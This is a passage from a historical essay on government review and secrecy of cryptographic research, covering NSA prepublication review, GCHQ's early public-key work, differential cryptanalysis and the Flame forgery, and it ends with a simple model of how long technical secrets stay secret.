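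Finally, he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for more control. The system remained voluntary until, in Inman's words, it "fell apart". But Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, twice warned scientists in early 1982 that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it themselves. According to Pierce, the NSA also threatened to enforce restrictive laws against cryptographers who did not cooperate.

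Officials also wanted to copy the arrangement. Bryen cited cryptology as an example of how to handle research on high-speed integrated circuits. That August, the Defense, State and Commerce departments threatened arms-export penalties to get more than 100 unclassified papers removed from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. Nothing links that episode to the study group, but it shows that Davida had reason to worry about how far the government's demands would go.

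Outside the group, the NSF's advisory committee on mathematics and computing shared Davida's opposition to the scheme. In June 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that the committee had called the scheme a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's job of furthering basic research. The committee wanted researchers only to inform the NSA of what their papers contained, and the agency could take legal action if it objected.

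An author could ignore the NSA under either scheme, but a polite author who received a request under the study group's plan would feel some pressure to negotiate. Under the committee's plan, the NSA would have to persuade a judge to stop the paper, with little legal basis for doing so, or it would appear as written.

### The NSA's fear of a "blockbuster"

The NSA was also unhappy with the system. It disliked the precedent of a voluntary arrangement, and it thought that reviewing a paper for security and for publication at the same time was dangerous. By the time its staff read a paper, the journal's editors already had a copy, and perhaps the referees did too. If the agency objected, it might have to try to retrieve copies from people it had never heard of. The same problem had arisen with Davida's secrecy order.

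The agency worried most that the review system would miss what Wallerstein calls a "blockbuster" paper, one that reported a radical breakthrough. It expected the danger to grow as commercial interest drew more researchers into the field.

Finding only two mild cases among 46 papers did not reassure the agency, because a blockbuster could be too rare to appear in so small a sample. Suppose that one paper in 1,000 is a blockbuster. A reviewer who reads 46 papers then has about a 95% chance of seeing none, so a quiet first year is likely. A field that publishes 100 papers a year would produce a blockbuster about once a decade, and one that publishes 1,000 would produce one about every year. Nobody knows the true rate, but if most of the possible harm comes from one rare paper, a reviewer's success with ordinary papers is weak evidence of how much protection the system gives.

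A voluntary system is also weakest when a paper reports a breakthrough. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Corrigan-Gibbs that a researcher who has made a breakthrough is "an interested party" who wants people to know about it. Such a researcher has the most reason to publish quickly and refuse cuts.

Compulsory review would have removed the author's choice, but the reviewer would still have had to recognise the breakthrough. The NSA had missed RSA at the grant stage, although a finished paper is much easier to judge than a vague proposal. Public-key cryptography and RSA were both in print before the study group first met, so the agency had already failed to prevent their publication and was preparing for another such breakthrough.

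### Why the system suited cryptography

Wallerstein was writing for a National Academy of Sciences panel on scientific communication and national security. He left open whether other fields could use the same system but identified three conditions that made cryptography unusual.

- The field was tiny. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Even if every author had complied, the NSA would have received fewer than two papers a week.
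- The reviewer was technically competent and used the subject in its own work. The NSA's staff made and broke codes, so they were well placed to see what a theorem meant for a real cipher machine.
- Problem papers were rare. The agency seldom had to ask an author for anything, and a system that runs on goodwill can survive a few requests more easily than a steady stream of them.

He thought these conditions did not hold elsewhere in science and technology, so the government would find it far harder there to judge what a single paper might do to national security.

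The NSA was competent to review the papers, but it also had an interest in keeping foreign ciphers weak. Under the study group's design, no one had the job of representing the banks and hospitals that needed strong ciphers. Walling and colleagues proposed that both national security and civilian interests be represented in decisions about patent secrecy orders, and the same idea would have made sense for papers. The number of problem papers was low partly because the NSA's staff decided what counted as a problem.

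Earlier experiments with voluntary censorship suggest that it also matters whether people know what to withhold and agree that it is dangerous. Pierce describes three American examples. During the First World War the government asked reporters to censor themselves, but the information came out in publications that had not joined the scheme. A Commerce Department office set up in 1954 had little success persuading businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad. The Office of Censorship, established in 1941, did much better. Its narrow code identified the types of military information that could help the enemy, and compliance was generally good.

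Physicists had gone further and stopped publishing on atomic research before the government understood the implications, because they saw a war coming. The Christian Science Monitor saw no such urgency in cryptology in 1981. The NSA also could not issue anything as precise as the wartime code. It could name broad subjects it wanted to review, but listing the specific results it feared would have told foreign governments where to look.

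## Why voluntary review lost its hold

Cryptographers kept sending papers to the NSA long after the two-year trial was due to end. Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the agency had received more than 500 by January 1988. That is nearly 90 a year since late 1982, close to the number of papers the whole field produced each year when the trial began. This is further evidence against the view, repeated by Pierce, that researchers ignored the scheme.

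The NSA's objections are harder to count. By 1988 the agency would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number" of papers, and Landau knew of at least one researcher who had not published because of an NSA request. The following year a spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93% of submissions (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). If she meant that those papers passed unchanged, the NSA was objecting to about one in 14, whereas it had objected to two of the first 46.

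Accounts differ on how the system ended. In *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (1994), Landau, Kent and colleagues wrote that it was still running, that the NSA made few requests and that researchers had felt no long-term chilling effect. Their panel included both Whitfield Diffie and an NSA official. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives the same account but cites that panel, so it adds little independent evidence. Corrigan-Gibbs, however, writes that the process lasted a decade, and Inman remembered it falling apart. Both versions could be true if researchers were still sending papers to the NSA in the mid-1990s but its replies no longer had much effect on who could get strong ciphers.

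### Inman's offer to the other sciences

In early 1982 Inman thought the system was working well enough to copy. On 7 January, as deputy director of the CIA, he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers should let intelligence agencies review their work. He predicted that refusal would bring a "tidal wave" of public outrage and restrictive laws. John Gilmore, a computer consultant who opposed controls on cryptography, later reposted the *Washington Post* story that reported the warning (Gilmore 1994, *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman*).

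A month later, in *Classifying Science* (1982), Inman explained that he wanted peer reviewers to consider possible harm to the nation along with scientific merit, once before the research started and again before publication. He named computer hardware and software, lasers, manufacturing procedures and crop projections as fields where publication could do damage. Authors would have a quick appeal and, where appropriate, compensation.

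Inman thought scientists were being "somewhat disingenuous" about their freedom, because they routinely let corporate sponsors hold back results to protect trade secrets. The comparison is limited, because a sponsor restricts people who have taken its money, while Inman also wanted to review scientists who had no connection with the government. He dismissed the demand that officials prove their case in public, saying that the reasons for secrecy were often more sensitive than the research and that congressional committees could check them in private.

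William Carey replied for the association in the same magazine. He imagined thousands of scientists queuing for clearance while CIA staff searched their proposals for key words. He could accept secrecy for narrow, clearly defined subjects such as nuclear weapons, and said that anyone who wanted to treat cryptology the same way should argue the case before Congress. He thought that nuclear secrecy had served American purposes reasonably well, but that it had not stopped other countries from discovering how to build the weapons.

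### The Corson report and Directive 189

That March the National Academy of Sciences and the Defense Department agreed to set up a panel on the dispute, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its 19 members included a former director of the NSA and Richard Atkinson, who had once offered the agency a university research programme. The list of fields it might examine included cryptology and artificial intelligence. The panel's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report, appeared that autumn.

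The Public Cryptography Study Group had worked without security clearances, but Corson's panel obtained them and heard three secret briefings from intelligence officials. Six members with the highest clearances attended two more. The panel still concluded that "very little" of the technology leaking to the Soviet Union came from open scientific communication, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Introduction to the Shattuck Report*. This made it much harder for officials to say that the scientists would change their minds if they could see the evidence.

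The panel recommended no restrictions on university research unless a technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
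- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

A paper on a new cipher could easily have met the first two conditions. Whether it would have met the last was more doubtful because, as Davida had pointed out, people outside the United States were also studying encryption.

For the few grey areas that met every condition but did not justify classification, the National Academy of Sciences panel would let a funding agency see a manuscript at the same time as the publisher and ask for changes within 60 days. The university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to count such restrictions, which would have helped with the problem that makes the NSA's record hard to judge. It thought the voluntary system for cryptography was "unlikely to be applicable" to other fields, though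 agencies could consider it where the right conditions existed.

Officials did not immediately follow this advice. The Harvard Crimson reported that by early 1985 several federal departments required prepublication review, including for research unrelated to national security. Scientific societies resisted, and *Controls on Sensitive Research* describes a vow by their presidents not to sponsor closed or restricted technical sessions at their meetings.

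President Reagan settled the general policy on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. Fundamental research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it. Agencies could not otherwise restrict how researchers conducted or reported the work unless a statute allowed it. This exception preserved patent secrecy orders and export controls, but the directive left little room for the panel's grey areas.

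Authors could still submit their papers to the NSA for voluntary review. But if the agency objected to an unclassified paper funded by a federal grant and the author would not change it, the government now had to classify the work, find a statute that applied, or allow publication.

### A secrecy order on something already public

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, worked with Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige at the Weizmann Institute in Israel on a way to prove identity without giving away a reusable secret. A credit card number is a poor proof of identity because anyone who sees it can use it again. Their scheme used zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

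A simplified version shows how it works. Everyone uses the same public number, the product of two large primes that nobody knows. Suppose it is 33. A smart card holds a secret number, 5, and its owner publishes the square, 25. To check the card, a shop's terminal and the card go through these steps:

1. The card picks a random number, say 7, squares it and divides by 33. It sends the remainder, 16.
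2. The terminal chooses at random whether to ask for the random number itself or for the random number multiplied by the secret.
3. If it asks for the random number, the card sends 7, and the terminal checks that 7² leaves a remainder of 16. If it asks for the product, the card computes 35 and sends the remainder, 2. The terminal squares this to get 4 and checks that 16 × 25 = 400 also leaves a remainder of 4.

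An impostor without the secret can prepare for one question but not both, and so is caught half the time in each round. The chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. An eavesdropper never sees both answers for the same random number, and each answer looks random by itself. Finding the secret from its published square is as hard as factoring the public number. The full scheme used several secrets at once to save time, and Landau estimated that it was about a hundred times faster than RSA-based methods.

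The three men applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986. The application mentioned potential military uses, so the Patent Office had to send it to the defence agencies. On 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline, the office imposed a secrecy order at the request of the US Army. Shamir had to warn every American who had learned of the research and report every foreigner who had. He faced the same penalties Davida had faced.

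It was far too late, because the inventors had spent the previous summer lecturing on the work in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley. The institute had also been mailing a summary to people who asked for it. Outerbridge had a copy in Toronto and, in *Closing the Barn Door, American Style* (1987), recommended that others request the paper too, since it was "sure to be a collectors' item".

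Shamir had submitted a paper to a computer science conference in New York, and he told the organisers that the order required them to destroy their copies. The organisers told colleagues, scientists at Bell Labs made telephone calls, and a *New York Times* reporter prepared a front-page story. Several of the researchers and the reporter contacted the NSA, which had not heard about the order before the Patent Office imposed it. Within two days the government withdrew the order, officially because the inventors were not American citizens.

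Shamir gave his talk on 26 May to about 300 people and thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes. The agency would not comment, so the account of its role rests on what Shamir and others believed. Landau suggested that the NSA wanted to stay on good terms with researchers because it could follow the competition's work much more easily if the competition sent in its papers. The NSA depended on researchers to submit papers voluntarily, so it had good reason to oppose an order that threatened one of them with prison.

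### Merkle's ciphers

By 1989 Ralph Merkle, who had stood on stage at Cornell in 1977 while Hellman presented his work, was at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. He had written a paper, "A Software Encryption Function," about two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. The Data Encryption Standard ran well on special chips but slowly on ordinary computers, and Merkle estimated that a cipher designed for software could be five to ten times as fast and equally secure.

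Khufu takes 64 bits of a message and splits them into two halves. The last eight bits of one half select an entry from a table of 256 random-looking numbers, and the program combines that entry with the other half. It then rotates the first half to bring new bits into position, swaps the halves and repeats, typically for 16 to 32 rounds. The program generates the tables from the user's key, so an eavesdropper does not know what they contain, and it switches to a new table every eight rounds. The key can be up to 512 bits long, compared with 56 for the government's standard at the time. Khafre is slower on long messages but needs no preparation, which makes it better for short ones.

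Xerox wanted a licence to export a program, so it showed the paper to the government. Company executives told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed it and preferred that Xerox not publish. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of any review. Xerox put off publication, but Merkle had already given copies to colleagues for comment, and one of them passed the paper to Gilmore.

On 13 July 1989, Gilmore offered copies of Merkle's paper for $10 on Usenet, a network of discussion groups (Gilmore 1989, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*). He posted the full text 21 minutes later, and the network carried it to more than 8,000 sites worldwide. Gilmore argued that the export rules exempted published information, so anyone could send the paper abroad once he had published it. He could not face criminal charges, according to Markoff, and Xerox decided not to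 sue.

Gilmore had heard that the NSA threatened to stop buying from Xerox, but there is no first-hand evidence of a threat. Merkle replied the same day that the agency had never suggested any harm to Xerox, and that he fully supported the company's decision. A Xerox vice president also denied that NSA pressure had played a part. A contributor to the discussion pointed out that companies sometimes act on pressure they expect but never receive, which would fit most of what both sides said.

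Merkle called the affair embarrassing. He said his paper was a draft with untested ideas and asked people to stop circulating it. Dennis Ritchie, co-creator of the Unix operating system, complained that everyone was discussing the NSA and ignoring the injury to Merkle. The leak made the NSA's reported objection moot, but it also took the decision to publish away from Merkle.

### What weakened the system

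Authors had never faced a penalty for ignoring the NSA's requests, but the system weakened once papers reached people who needed nothing from the agency. Xerox sold equipment to the government and wanted an export licence, whereas Gilmore wrote, "I do not sell anything to the NSA."

As the field grew, such people became more common than they had been in the small circle Wallerstein described. The NSA could probably still read 90 papers a year easily, but it could not know everyone who might receive a draft. A bad reputation among colleagues is also less of a threat to somebody outside the group.

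The Shamir case also showed that American restrictions had limited reach over foreign research. Israelis had done the work in Israel with Israeli money, and even a compulsory order backed by prison terms did not last. American reviewers could ask foreign authors for their papers, but persuading Americans to delay publication did little good if someone abroad was about to publish the same result.

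Electronic distribution mostly made an existing problem worse. RSA had already spread widely by post, but with Usenet one person could reach thousands of sites before the agency had time to object. The agency had no editor to telephone and no practical way to retrieve the copies.

Commercial demand probably weakened voluntary review the most. Inman himself blamed the "explosion" of uses for cryptography. According to the National Research Council, the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used the Data Encryption Standard by 1986. Landau and colleagues reported that by 1991 Apple, IBM and Microsoft were customers of the company selling RSA's digital signatures. Reviewers could still ask for cuts in new papers, but companies were already selling ideas from earlier ones.

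The NSA also tried to slow the spread of strong encryption by influencing research grants and the government's technical standards, and it relied on these methods more as the market grew. Congress tried to limit the NSA's role in standards with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which put a civilian agency in charge. A House report on the law criticized the NSA's "numerous attempts" to stop or control academic work, and listed prepublication review as one of its methods. But a 1989 agreement between the two agencies gave a joint working group the right to review security techniques before they became public. The NSA then designed the government's digital signature standard. Officials did not want people to be able to encrypt messages with it.

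Export controls covered products as well as information. In 1996 most encryption with keys longer than 40 bits was still on the State Department's list of munitions, and researchers were challenging the rules in court.

### Whether delay was worth having

Inman came to think he had worried about the wrong thing, and by 2014 he was as concerned about protecting private computers as Hellman had been in the 1970s. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the NSA had wanted the Data Encryption Standard to protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country with a dedicated code-breaking effort. That compromise left a serious gap, because such a country is likely to steal military designs held by private contractors.

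Hellman, too, said he regretted listening to his ego during the fight and not trying harder to understand both sides, although he would still have done most of the same things.

The case for delay is that it let the NSA read messages for more years. Inman recalled that foreign governments encrypted less than the agency had projected, and Corrigan-Gibbs judged the agency's influence over standards "particularly effective". If a foreign ministry kept a weak cipher for ten extra years, the intelligence could have been very valuable, and outsiders would have no way to estimate its value.

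Inman attributed the slow spread of encryption to a lack of demand outside governments. This seems inconsistent with his remark about an explosion of uses, unless the explosion came later. A reader commenting on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014) thought the agency had helped to keep demand low, because export rules made encryption more expensive by forcing companies to maintain separate versions of their products for American and foreign customers. The reader offered no figures, but the explanation is plausible. If the reader is right, controls on products caused the delay.

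Voluntary review probably contributed much less. Public-key cryptography and RSA were published before it began, and the NSA asked for few changes. The main uncertainty is the content of the work that at least one researcher withheld at the agency's request. If it described a weakness in a cipher that a foreign government was using, withholding it could have been worth more to the NSA than all the minor changes it obtained.

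## Cryptographic discoveries made first in secret and again in public

It is usually impossible to measure how long a discovery stays secret before someone leaks it or an outsider makes it independently, because outsiders seldom learn when the insiders made it. Cryptography has two cases in which both dates are well documented. British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and American academics did the same between 1974 and 1977. IBM's cipher designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack, by 1974, but nobody published it until about sixteen years later.

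### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces struggled to manage the huge quantity of secret keys they needed. James Ellis worked on the problem at CESG, the code-making branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, had thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret.

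He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone about a way to protect speech. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line, then subtracts it from what arrives. An eavesdropper hears only the mixture. The two speakers don't need to share a secret because the receiver takes part in the encryption.

Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, proved that digital messages could in principle work in a similar way. He imagined three enormous look-up tables, which the eavesdropper could also have:

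1. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry to the sender.
2. The sender uses that entry and the message to find a number in the second table, and sends it back.
3. The recipient looks up this number in the third table, along with the original random number, and finds the message.

The first table lists its entries in random order, so an eavesdropper who wants to work backwards has to search all of it, which is about 10³⁰ entries for 100-bit numbers. The other two tables would need the square of that many, so nobody could ever build them, and Ellis needed a formula that would do what the tables did.

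*The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) reports that GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no reason in principle why the idea should fail but could not think of a way to implement it. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem from 1970 to 1973 without useful results.

Clifford Cocks joined the agency in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory. About six weeks later, his mentor described the problem to him in mathematical terms. Cocks realised he needed a calculation that was easy to do and hard to undo, and thought of multiplying primes. He told the magazine Chalkdust (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*) that he had the basis of a method overnight, and that not knowing how many people had already failed had helped.

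*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 20 November 1973) describes the method in about a page. It is essentially RSA, except that the exponent is always N, the product of the two primes, whereas RSA's users can choose it. With the primes 3 and 11 from the earlier example, the message 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder when 4³³ is divided by 33. RSA gave the same answer with an exponent of 3.

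Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, found another method in January 1974 and a simpler version that autumn. Suppose two people publicly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. One picks a secret number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The other picks 4, computes 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. The first person now computes 5³ = 125 and the second computes 8⁴ = 4,096. Both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so 4 is their shared key. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 5 but has to work out one of the secret numbers, which takes far too long when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

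GCHQ told its intelligence allies about the discovery but did not use it. The research was meant to save money, but the method would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. CESG also worried about authentication, meaning how to be sure who had sent a key.

### The same ideas in California and Massachusetts

In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle, then a Berkeley undergraduate, thought of a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public. In his scheme, one person sends the other a million small puzzles, each containing a different key. The recipient solves one by trial and error and tells the sender which one it was, without revealing the key. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle was chosen and must solve half of them on average to find the key. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, estimated that the recipient would need about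 a minute and an eavesdropper with similar equipment about a year.

Merkle's lecturer rejected his work on public-key cryptography as a course project. Merkle recounts in *Public-Key Cryptography* that a journal turned down his paper in 1975 after a reviewer, whom the journal called an "experienced cryptography expert", wrote that the paper was not in the mainstream of the field. It was published in 1978.

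In May 1975 Whitfield Diffie thought of giving each person a public key and a private one. He wanted people to be able to sign digital messages and to share keys without trusting a central office. According to van Oorschot in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, the government's plan for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) also influenced Diffie. He suspected that the government would approve only a cipher it could break, and began to wonder how a designer might build in a trapdoor that only one party could use.

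Diffie and Martin Hellman mailed out a paper on public-key cryptography in December 1975, before they had a working example. Hellman found one in May 1976, and it was essentially Williamson's method. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman produced RSA in April 1977.

| Idea | Found in secret | Found in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a shared secret | January 1970, Ellis | Autumn 1974, Merkle; May 1975, Diffie | About 5 years |
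| Encryption based on factoring | November 1973, Cocks | April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange based on exponents | Autumn 1974, Williamson | May 1976, Hellman | About 1½ years |

Williamson did not write up the simpler version of his method until August 1976, two months after Diffie had described the same thing at a conference in New York. The academics also turned the concept into a working system faster, taking 23 months to get from Diffie's idea to RSA, while GCHQ took 46 to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's note. The samples are tiny, but one likely reason is that Diffie and Hellman sent the problem to anyone who might be interested, while Ellis could discuss it only with people with clearance.

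In October 1976 an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, wrote a memo headed "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history centre, quotes the memo and a 1979 warning by Robert Kibler, an agency mathematician. Kibler expected the agency's technical lead to erode as outsiders discovered ideas "which formerly were known (as we suppose) only to us".

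GCHQ kept its own work secret for another 21 years. When Diffie took Ellis to a pub in 1982 and asked how he had invented the technique, Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" The agency published the papers in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

GCHQ seems to have gained little from its few years' lead, since it was not using the method. The public may not have lost much time either. By Cocks's account, experimental hardware appeared around 1980 and commercial products around 1985, so a lack of computing power delayed the technology longer than secrecy did.

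Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ had found the mathematics but never understood its significance. This is a little harsh, because Ellis's 1970 report mentioned setting keys remotely as a worthwhile use. But outside researchers quickly went beyond what GCHQ knew. GCHQ was still worrying about authentication when Diffie and Hellman's first paper showed Ellis a solution. Its staff also failed to anticipate the knapsack cipher that Merkle and Hellman published, although the cipher turned out to be weak.

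### Differential cryptanalysis

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds. In each round, it combines half of the data with part of the key using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then feeds the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages through the cipher. A codebreaker can't work out the S-box inputs for a single message, because unknown key bits affect all of them. Suppose six bits of one message are 110101 and the same bits of the other are 000001. XORing them gives a difference of 110100. If the key bits are 101010, the S-box receives 011111 for one message and 101011 for the other, which also differ by 110100. Any other key would give the same difference, because the key cancels out when the two inputs are XORed.

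The S-box then changes the difference, but not quite at random. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives the example of the first S-box and an input difference of 110100. Only eight of the sixteen possible output differences can occur, and one of them occurs for eight of the 32 possible input pairs, so an attacker who guesses that one is right a quarter of the time. By linking such guesses from round to round, the attacker can predict the difference between the final ciphertexts. When a pair matches the prediction, the guesses were probably right, and the attacker can use the pair to narrow down the key.

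The attack needs many pairs because the probabilities multiply. If a prediction depends on 20 S-boxes and the guess for each one is right a quarter of the time, all 20 guesses are right about once in a trillion tries. A well-designed cipher makes each guess unlikely to be right and forces the attacker to make many of them.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, revealed that the team had deliberately made it resistant to differential cryptanalysis. The team knew about the attack by 1974 and called it the "T attack". It chose S-boxes in which, for any nonzero input difference, no more than eight of the 32 pairs of inputs with that difference produced the same output difference. It also arranged the wiring between rounds so that a small change would spread to many S-boxes. IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, it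 had concluded that explaining them would reveal a technique that worked against many other ciphers and would weaken the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

IBM would not explain the S-boxes because doing so would have revealed the attack they were designed to resist. Its refusal led many outsiders to suspect a hidden weakness.

Differential cryptanalysis became public in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of its ideas to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT that then had four rounds. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their own work that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a version of DES with eight rounds instead of the full sixteen, but did not explain how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on FEAL. That July, Biham and Shamir reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990) that they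 could break eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.

The attack was much less useful against the full cipher. In Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), the attacker had to choose about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) messages and have them encrypted by a machine that held the secret key. Coppersmith considered this infeasible. The book says that IBM's team kept quiet for 18 years, counting up to when Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir about the earlier discovery. The gap between the two discoveries was about 14 years if measured to when Biham and Shamir started work, or 16 if measured to publication.

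### Why one gap was so much longer

Other people were studying DES in the meantime. In 1985 David Chaum and Jan-Hendrik Evertse found a shortcut, but proved that it could not work on eight or more rounds. In 1987 Donald Davies described an attack that needed more messages than the cipher could encode. DES was the one well-known cipher designed to resist differential cryptanalysis. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to its structure made it much weaker, so differential cryptanalysis would probably have been easier to discover on a weaker cipher. FEAL was such a cipher, and they credited it with motivating the first version of their attack.

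With public-key cryptography, by contrast, people had a practical reason to ask the right question. The new standard was expected to bring encryption to businesses that had no couriers to deliver keys, and computer scientists were already interested in calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. Two of Diffie's colleagues at Stanford suggested the most important examples. John Gill proposed exponentiation, and Donald Knuth pointed out how hard it is to factor the product of two primes. Once Diffie had stated the problem, it could be solved with mathematics that number theorists already knew.

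The secret kept longer was also potentially far more useful. An agency that knew differential cryptanalysis could try it on foreign ciphers for years, though nobody has published evidence of how often that worked. Meanwhile, civilian designers kept inventing ciphers without knowing about the technique. NTT replaced its broken four-round FEAL with an eight-round version, which differential cryptanalysis also defeated. Biham and Shamir also used it to attack versions of Merkle's cipher Khafre with a limited number of rounds.

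### The forged signature in Flame

Some secret methods stay unpublished even when academics are working on the same problem. In May 2012, security researchers discovered the spyware Flame, mostly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update, which required a signature that seemed to come from Microsoft.

A digital signature usually covers a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a hash function, not the file itself. MD5, a hash function from 1991, gives a 128-bit fingerprint. If attackers can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision), they can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other. Chinese researchers published the first MD5 collisions in 2004, but their two files could differ only in a random-looking section. In 2007 Marc Stevens and colleagues found a way to start from two different texts and add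 a short block to each so that the fingerprints matched. They released their software in June 2009, believing that certificate issuers had stopped using MD5.

Microsoft had overlooked a licensing service that still used MD5, and the creators of the Flame malware apparently used that service to forge a certificate in February 2010. Stevens assumed that they had used his collision-finding program. He had only one of the two matching certificates, but he reconstructed the colliding part of the other and found that they had used a different, unpublished method. CWI, the Amsterdam research institute where he worked, said in 2012 that the method had required "world-class cryptanalysis" and might have been in development before Stevens released his software.

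Fillinger and Stevens later analysed the attack in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* and found "no indications at all of superior techniques". They estimated that it took about 2⁴⁹·³ computations of MD5's core function, compared with 2⁴⁴·⁵⁵ for the published attack, or about 27 times as much work. Flame's creators may have built their tool before the public one existed, or may have had some other reason to prefer it.

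The variant therefore stayed secret for at least two years and four months, although anybody could have downloaded a better attack for most purposes. Flame's creators probably gained more from knowing about Microsoft's mistake than from the new mathematics. They also lost the secret by using it, whereas an agency can decrypt intercepted messages without leaving such evidence of its method. Flame had to present its forged certificate to every computer it infected this way, so the people who caught it had evidence of the attack.

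### A simple model of shelf life

Suppose that k outside teams are working in a field, that each has a chance h per year of finding the secret idea, and that it leaks at a rate of l per year. In a very short time Δt, the chance that the secret ends is about (kh + l)Δt. Multiplying together the chances of surviving many such short periods gives:

```
chance it is still secret after t years = exp(−(kh + l)t)
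mean shelf life = 1 / (kh + l)
```

The table uses h = 0.05, so that one team alone would take 20 years on average, and l = 0.02, or one leak every 50 years. These numbers are illustrative.

| Outside teams (k) | Still secret after 2 years | Mean shelf life | Secrets that end with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 14.3 years | 29% |
| 2 | 79% | 8.3 years | 17% |
| 10 | 35% | 1.9 years | 4% |
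| 50 | 0.6% | 4.8 months | 0.8% |

Better security extends secrecy much more when there are few competitors. If the owner halves the leak rate, the mean shelf life with two outside teams rises from 8.3 years to 9.1. With 50 teams, which is probably closer to a leading AI company's position, it rises by less than a day.

The sixteen years that differential cryptanalysis stayed secret are weak evidence of how long similar secrets last on average. Under this model, one secret lasting sixteen years is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a true mean anywhere from about four years to more than 600. Luck could even explain the difference between the two cases. If the mean were ten years for both, a secret would have a 20% chance of lasting at least sixteen years and a 41% chance of ending within the five years and four months between Ellis's proof and Diffie's idea.

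The model also assumes that the teams work independently and that their chances stay the same from year to year. In practice they often depend on the same prerequisite. Suppose no team can find the idea until something like FEAL or the DES project appears, and that this takes ten years on average. Ignoring leaks, the mean shelf life with 50 teams is then 10.4 years instead of five months. Adding more teams would hardly shorten it, but once the prerequisite appeared, several teams might find the idea at almost the same time.

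The public discoverers of public-key cryptography did not work independently of each other either. Diffie heard about Merkle's problem from a mutual friend, Peter Blatman, and at first persuaded Blatman that it was impossible. "But I went back to thinking about the problem," Diffie said, as quoted by Merkle in a talk. Later, Blatman received a copy of Diffie and Hellman's paper, which led Merkle to contact them. Treating these people as separate teams, each with a fixed chance of making the discovery, ignores how much they helped one another.

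A hint that a solution exists can raise h sharply. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* reports that Cocks and Williamson each took less than an hour to find a method after learning of Ellis's idea. If a hint made each team ten times as likely to succeed, the mean shelf life with two teams would fall from 8.3 years to just under one. But hints do not always help this much. Cocks's colleagues had known about Ellis's proof for more than three years without making progress. DES was also a hint that anyone could examine, and researchers worked out several of its design rules without publishing the attack those rules were meant to resist.

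A second discoverer may also keep the discovery secret. If a Soviet agency had found differential cryptanalysis in 1980, the NSA would have lost some of its advantage even though the idea remained unpublished. The model can treat a foreign agency as one more team, but nobody can use the public record to check when that agency made its discovery.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude any attack that no outsider has found and no agency has declassified. Discoveries could therefore typically stay secret for longer than these examples suggest. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether theirs was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to tell them.

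## How long AI training methods stay secret

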